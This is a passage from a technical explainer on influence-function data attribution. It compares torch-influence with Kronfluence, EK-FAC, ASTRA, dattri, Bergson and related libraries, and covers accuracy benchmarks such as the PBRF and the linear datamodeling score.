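The scores match the PBRF closely partly because the influence formula is a first-order approximation to it. The experiments show that the approximation is accurate for small networks, but they don't show that the PBRF measures what a user wants to know. It is a reasonable target for finding examples that the current model relies on, but a poor one for deciding whether to delete data before training a new model from scratch.

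The solver may also look more accurate than it is. The depths and scales Bae and colleagues used would, by the rule of thumb for early stopping, add damping of between 0.001 and 0.1, often much more than the damping they set. They also computed the PBRF with a limited number of gradient steps, so it may share some of this bias. Klochkov and Liu also used the PBRF in their fine-tuning test. They deliberately matched its batch size, learning rate and number of steps to LiSSA's, and some large scores still disagreed.

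The transformer is the closest of the tested models to a modern language model, and it had by far the largest linearisation error. It had only two layers, and Bae and colleagues measured its output distances but did not report how well the scores predicted changes in its test loss. Their results therefore give little assurance about large language models.

### Randomness in retraining

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) explain the poor match with retraining differently in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Training depends on the random initial parameters and the order of the batches, so the same dataset can produce many different models. They argue that an attribution method should predict how removing an example changes the distribution of outcomes, not the result of one run.

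Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes that distribution. If it shifted the average test loss by a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs, detecting the shift at two standard errors would take about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. A low correlation with single runs may therefore reflect retraining noise rather than an error in the scores. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that common attribution methods can approximate the leave-one-out distribution well.

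Bae and colleagues retrained once per deletion, keeping the initial parameters and batch order the same to reduce noise. Their low correlations therefore cannot show whether the scores would also fail to predict the average effect of a deletion over many runs.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive influence functions without assuming that the training loss is convex. They start from unrolled differentiation, which tracks how the parameters respond to an example's weight throughout training. At each step, the curvature of the loss on the current batch changes the accumulated response, and if the batch contains the example, the example's gradient is added. LiSSA's recursion has much the same form, but it keeps the parameters fixed at their final values.

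They prove that when training converges to a local minimum, this response converges to the influence formula plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof assumes a suitably decaying learning rate, sufficiently fast convergence, and an example whose gradient has no component in the flat directions. On a small regression dataset, the correlation between the two methods reached about 0.9 late in training, and the flat component had little effect on the predictions.

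A second derivation treats the final parameters as a random draw that strongly favours low training loss. Shifting each draw by the influence estimate gives nearly the best approximation to training without the example, in the limit where only the lowest-loss parameters have any probability.

These results better support using the formula on neural networks, but both describe models at a minimum of the loss. They don't justify treating scores from a network whose training stopped early as predictions of what full retraining would produce.

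A score from one trained model is a noisy estimate of the average effect across training runs. Averaging scores over several independently trained models would reduce the noise, but torch-influence handles one model at a time, so each model needs its own solves. Comparing several models can also reveal effects that an average would miss. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues identified training images whose removal changed the variance between runs but hardly changed the mean.

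### Removing groups of examples

Removing a group of training examples usually has a larger effect than removing one, so the effect is easier to distinguish from noise. Basu and colleagues suggested testing groups for this reason. The standard estimate of a group's effect is the sum of its members' scores, which a torch-influence user can compute directly.

In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested this sum on three image classifiers. They removed 100 random groups from each training set and predicted the change in loss on 100 test images. The sums ranked the groups accurately but predicted the size of the effects less accurately.

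One reason is that the formula still uses the curvature of the full dataset after the group is removed. Removing the 6 from the original four-target example leaves three quarters of the curvature, and dividing the predicted move of 0.75 by that fraction gives the correct move of 1.

Choi and colleagues correct for the missing curvature by splitting each group into clusters and rescaling each cluster's contribution. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions. On dog and fish photographs with 30% of the training set removed, the median R² was 0.891 with one scaling factor for the whole group and 0.945 with two clusters. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 1% removed, R² rose from 0.965 to 0.975. Splitting the group also reveals large effects in opposite directions that cancel to a total near zero.

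These figures measure agreement with the PBRF, not with retraining. The PBRF has become a common reference point, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives it its own subsection. When comparing accuracy figures from different papers, it helps to check which reference each one uses.

### The Dogfish example and documented uses

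torch-influence's bundled Dogfish example avoids most of the problems with deep networks because it trains only the top layer of Inceptionv3. The frozen layers turn each photograph into a fixed list of features, and the top layer is then a logistic regression on those features. With an L2 penalty, the loss has a single optimum, so the starting point doesn't matter and training to convergence is cheap. The outputs are also linear in the trainable parameters, so the Gauss-Newton Hessian is exact.

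Inceptionv3's top layer receives 2,048 features. With one output, the layer has 2,049 trainable parameters including the bias, and its Hessian takes about 17 MB, so `AutogradInfluenceModule` can invert it directly. The scores can then predict the effects of leave-one-out retraining of the top layer well.

The main documented use of the library is in the 2022 paper by Bae and colleagues, who ran their experiments in both PyTorch and JAX but did not say which they used for each. It is therefore unclear which results came from torch-influence. There is no confirmed use of the library in other published research.

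## How does torch-influence compare with Kronfluence and other later tools?

torch-influence starts a new solve for every query, and on a large network each solve can take thousands of Hessian-vector products. Several later libraries avoid this by fitting an approximate curvature matrix once and reusing its inverse. A common choice is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Before that, the largest models anyone had analysed with influence functions were vision transformers with 300 million.

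### How EK-FAC works

EK-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton Hessian one layer at a time. A linear layer multiplies its input vector a by a matrix of weights. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, the gradient with respect to the weights is the matrix gaᵀ. EK-FAC therefore needs only statistics about a and g:

1. Run the model on training data and record a and g at each layer. The labels for this pass are random draws from the model's own predictions, not the labels in the dataset.
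2. Average aaᵀ to get a matrix A, and ggᵀ to get a matrix S. Multiplying every entry of A by every entry of S (the Kronecker product) gives an approximation to the layer's full curvature matrix, but the method never writes this product out.
3. Find the eigenvectors of A and S. Pairing them gives the eigenvectors of the large matrix.
4. Pass over the data again and measure the average squared gradient along each paired eigenvector. These averages become the eigenvalues.
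5. To answer a query, express the test gradient in terms of the eigenvectors, divide each component by its eigenvalue plus the damping, and convert the result back.

Only the last step repeats for each query.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has 10¹² entries, or 4 TB. A and S have 10⁶ entries each. EK-FAC stores their eigenvectors and a million eigenvalues, which take 12 MB in total, three times as much as the weights. This ratio is higher when the numbers of inputs and outputs differ. For example, it is 5.25 for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs.

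EK-FAC differs from the older K-FAC method in step 4, where K-FAC multiplies the eigenvalues of A and S together. Suppose a layer has one weight. Half the time its input is 1 and its output gradient is 3, and half the time its input is 3 and its output gradient is 1. The weight's gradient is the product of the two, which is always 3, so the correct curvature is 9. K-FAC averages the squared inputs and the squared output gradients separately and gets 5 × 5 = 25, whereas EK-FAC gets 9.

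*Under the Influence* found no clear improvement from this correction in tests on GPT-2-style models and used plain K-FAC. Those tests used compressed gradients, so the result may not hold for full gradients.

Drawing labels from the model's predictions makes the averages match the Gauss-Newton Hessian for standard classifiers and language models. Using the real labels is a common shortcut. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) compared both methods on a small language model and got almost identical rankings of 500,000 training sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.998. Because the drawn labels are random, two fits can differ. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that repeating an EK-FAC computation with the same settings sometimes gave different results, probably for this reason.

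### Why more computation does not remove EK-FAC's error

EK-FAC ignores the curvature that links one layer to another. For example, a linear network with two layers of one weight each outputs w₁w₂x. If both weights are 1, the only training input is x = 1, and the loss is squared error, all four entries of the Gauss-Newton Hessian are 1, but EK-FAC sets the two off-diagonal entries to 0. For a test gradient of (1, 1) and a damping of 0.01, the exact s_test is (0.50, 0.50), and EK-FAC gives (0.99, 0.99).

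Fitting on more data would not change that answer. In this example, the error doubles every score, which does not change the ranking. In a larger network, the error differs between directions, so it can change the ranking as well as the scores.

Other approximations add to the error. In a transformer, the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over the tokens in a passage. Grosse and colleagues treat the tokens as independent when they form A and S, and use the summed gradients only to refit the eigenvalues. They also compute influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and omit the attention layers and embeddings.

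Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and its solves were orders of magnitude faster.

### Kronfluence

Kronfluence packages this method for PyTorch. An early README, preserved in a GitHub fork of *Kronfluence*, lists Juhan Bae, Omkar Dige and Adil Asif as its three main contributors. Bae also co-wrote the paper behind torch-influence. The user defines a task, calls `fit_all_factors()` once, then calls `compute_pairwise_scores()`. The result is a table with one row per query and one column per training example, whereas torch-influence would need a separate call for each row.

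Kronfluence saves more computation as the number of queries grows. At the lower LiSSA setting that Bae and colleagues used, each solve takes 25,000 mini-batch curvature products, so 100 queries take 2.5 million. Kronfluence needs no further curvature products once it has fitted the factors.

Both libraries have to compute the training gradients, which would take as much compute as pretraining for a full pretraining corpus. Kronfluence can compute each training gradient once and compare it with a batch of queries. Grosse and colleagues fitted hundreds of queries in memory by compressing each layer's preconditioned query gradient to a rank-32 matrix, with negligible error.

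However, Kronfluence supports only certain layers. The README on Ecosyste.ms' *Kronfluence* page lists only `nn.Linear` and `nn.Conv2d`, so embeddings and normalisation layers contribute nothing to the scores, and users have to rewrite custom layers. For example, Hugging Face's version of GPT-2 uses a `Conv1D` class that users must replace with `nn.Linear`. torch-influence accepts any model whose loss PyTorch can differentiate twice. Its solver error also shrinks as the user runs more steps, while EK-FAC's bias remains.

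Kronfluence can spread work across several GPUs, while torch-influence uses a single device. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran Kronfluence's EK-FAC on a 14-billion-parameter model using one machine with eight A100 GPUs. They also found that Kronfluence's helper function for splitting a model across GPUs fails if some parameters are frozen, and that Kronfluence misses the expert layers in recent mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their layers. They develop a competing library, so they had an interest in finding such problems.

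The current version of Kronfluence appears to be 1.0.1. The *kronfluence* page on DepScope, a software package index, gives 17 July 2024 as the date of the last update. The release notes on Safety CLI's *Kronfluence* page describe another attribution method, SOURCE, as forthcoming, but Quirke and colleagues still listed it as missing in June 2026.

Several recent studies have applied EK-FAC influence functions to language models:

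- *Test of Time* (2025) used Kronfluence to study benchmark contamination, the problem of test material leaking into training data. For each of a set of scientific papers, it compared influence on a fill-in-the-blank question with influence on a question that needs several steps of reasoning.
- Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, compared influence with BM25, a standard keyword-search method. On the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2, the two methods' top 100 documents overlapped by 11%. Scoring 100,000 documents for one prompt took about an hour on 16 V100 GPUs, so they suggest using keyword search to pick candidates and influence to re-rank them.
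- Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for fine-tuning examples that affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They tested four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the scores identified examples worth editing but did not reliably predict the effect of removing them. Deleting the selected examples, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in those examples changed the models' behaviour much more than rewriting the answers in randomly chosen ones.

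### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is now a popular way to compare the accuracy of attribution methods. A researcher draws many random subsets of the training data, retrains the model on each, and records the model's output for one test example. To predict the output for a subset, the researcher adds up the attribution scores of the training examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and recorded outputs, usually averaged over many test examples.

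The one-parameter model, with training targets 1, 2, 3 and 6 and a test target of 4, has six subsets of two targets. The sums below use the scores that torch-influence gives for it:

| Targets kept | Sum of scores | Test loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.25 | 1.125 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.50 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.75 | 3.125 |

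A higher sum predicts a lower loss. The LDS is 0.90 rather than 1 because the scores rank 3 and 6 as the best pair, but their mean of 4.5 overshoots the test target.

Unlike agreement with the PBRF, the LDS compares predictions with the results of real retraining. A good LDS is also easier to achieve than accurate predictions of single deletions, because leaving out half the data has a much larger effect than leaving out one example.

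### ASTRA

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, used the LDS to test whether a more accurate solver gives more accurate attributions. Bae and Grosse are among the co-authors. Their method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to speed up the series behind LiSSA. Each step updates an estimate u of s_test:

**u ← u − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(G + λI)u − v]**

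Here v is the test gradient, G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian on a random mini-batch, P is the EK-FAC approximation, λ is the damping and α is the step size. The term in square brackets, averaged over batches, is zero only at the exact answer, so P affects how fast the estimate converges but not the value it converges to.

LiSSA makes slow progress where the curvature is low, and multiplying by EK-FAC's inverse lengthens the steps in those directions.

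ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC answer and corrects it. In the two-weight example above, it would start at (0.99, 0.99) and reach (0.51, 0.51) after 200 steps with α = 0.01, close to the exact answer of (0.50, 0.50).

Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA in seven settings:

- **Regression:** a multilayer perceptron on each of two small datasets, Concrete and Parkinsons.
- **Image classification:** multilayer perceptrons on MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), and a convolutional network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10.
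- **Language:** GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text.
- **Unfinished training:** a version of FashionMNIST with random labels on 30% of the training examples and only three epochs of training.

They computed the LDS from 100 random halves of each training set and 100 test examples, averaging over several random seeds for each half. For GPT-2 alone, this took 1,000 fine-tuning runs. The quantity to predict was the absolute error for regression and the margin in favour of the correct class for classification.

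The experiments compared ASTRA with EK-FAC as the solver for both influence functions and SOURCE. SOURCE follows an example's effect through training by dividing the run into a few segments, so it does not assume that training converged. The other baselines were TracIn, which adds up dot products of gradients from several checkpoints, and TRAK, which uses randomly compressed gradients.

ASTRA beat EK-FAC in almost all settings. With influence functions, its LDS was around 0.5 in many settings. Averaging the scores from several independently trained models often raised this to 0.6.

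The largest improvement was on ResNet-9, where an ensemble using ASTRA scored 0.6 and EK-FAC scored 0.25. If the 0.25 is for a single model, part of that gap comes from averaging rather than the solver. But a large gap is plausible because EK-FAC needs extra assumptions for convolutional layers, such as uncorrelated gradients at different positions in an image.

Averaging over models also helped more when the solves were more accurate. On FashionMNIST, much of ASTRA's advantage appeared only with an ensemble. Wang and colleagues suggest that the main limit is solver error in some settings and the assumption of a single optimum in others, which averaging helps to correct.

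ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations, while LiSSA progressed more slowly. ASTRA was also easier to tune. A step size of 0.01 worked best for it in all four settings where Wang and colleagues plotted convergence, whereas the best step size for LiSSA ranged from 0.01 to 1. LiSSA's range corresponds to a `scale` between 100 and 1 in torch-influence.

In a further experiment on MNIST and FashionMNIST, Wang and colleagues showed why convergence matters. When they restricted the solution to directions with curvature above a threshold, the LDS dropped substantially. The LDS also kept rising during a solve after the high-curvature directions had converged. Stopping LiSSA early or using heavy damping shrinks the solution's components in the low-curvature directions that Wang and colleagues found to be useful.

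These results help explain why LiSSA did poorly in some published comparisons, occasionally worse than a plain dot product of gradients. They also qualify Grosse and colleagues' finding that EK-FAC is about as accurate as LiSSA. The two papers used different references, and a LiSSA run that stops too soon is not a strong baseline. With `gnh=True` and enough steps, torch-influence approaches the same answer as ASTRA, but more slowly.

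Kronfluence 1.0.1 predates ASTRA. A torch-influence user could try a related speed-up with `CGInfluenceModule`, which passes extra arguments to SciPy's `cg` function, whose `M` argument accepts an approximate inverse. The user would have to compute the EK-FAC factors separately and arrange them in torch-influence's parameter order.

### Other libraries

simple-influence comes from the same GitHub account as Kronfluence and is a different project from AllenNLP's module of almost the same name. It is a short reference implementation of EK-FAC and SOURCE, and its README directs anyone who needs a production tool to Kronfluence.

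Its README also describes a way to choose the damping. With a single training segment, SOURCE reduces to an EK-FAC influence function with a damping of 1/(learning rate × number of updates). A learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 updates would give 0.01. torch-influence users could use this formula to choose a starting value for `damp`.

dattri is the closest of the later libraries to torch-influence in its choice of solvers. dattri's *Attributors* documentation lists direct inversion, conjugate gradient and LiSSA. It adds Arnoldi iteration, which keeps only the directions with the largest eigenvalues, and DataInf, a closed-form approximation. Users can restrict the calculation to named layers.

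pyDVL combines influence functions with methods that estimate how much each training example is worth to a model's overall performance. The README on Ecosyste.ms' *pydvl* page uses the same sign convention as torch-influence, and the library can write scores to disk in chunks when the full table is too large for memory.

Captum is a general interpretability library for PyTorch. Its *Influential Examples* documentation covers TracInCP, a version of TracIn that needs saved checkpoints but no Hessian solve, and a method that looks for training examples with similar internal activations.

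Bergson, from the research group EleutherAI, is the newest of these libraries. Its *Influence Functions & Preconditioners* documentation lists K-FAC, EK-FAC and several other curvature approximations. Bergson can also save training gradients to disk so that it does not have to recompute them for later queries.

| Library | Main methods | Layer restrictions | Multi-GPU | Release history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
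| torch-influence | Direct inversion, conjugate gradient, LiSSA | None, if the loss is twice differentiable | No | 2022; last push June 2024 |
| Kronfluence | K-FAC, EK-FAC | Linear, Conv2d | Yes | 2024; version 1.0.1, July 2024 |
| simple-influence | EK-FAC, SOURCE, TracIn, TRAK | EK-FAC: Linear, Conv2d, LayerNorm, BatchNorm2d, Embedding; SOURCE: Linear, Conv2d | No | 2023; SOURCE added June 2024 |
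| dattri | Direct inversion, conjugate gradient, LiSSA, Arnoldi, DataInf, EK-FAC | None stated for the iterative solvers | No | Paper published 2024 |
| pyDVL | Direct inversion and others | None stated | None described in README | 15 releases; latest 0.10.0 |
| Captum | TracInCP, activation similarity | Fast gradients only for Linear, Conv2d | None described | First released 2019 |
| Bergson | K-FAC, EK-FAC, SOURCE, TrackStar, MAGIC | Linear | Yes | Paper published June 2026 |

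Two of Bergson's methods are new to this comparison. TrackStar compresses gradients to search very large training sets. MAGIC differentiates through the entire training run instead of relying on the curvature at the end.

Quirke and colleagues compared Bergson's methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, using 400 retrained models and 50 test items. The LDS was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. MAGIC's lead suggests that much of the error in influence functions comes from using only the final model. But MAGIC must run the training itself and save intermediate states, so it cannot trace a downloaded model's behaviour to its pretraining data. torch-influence, Kronfluence and the other influence-function tools need only the final parameters and the training data.
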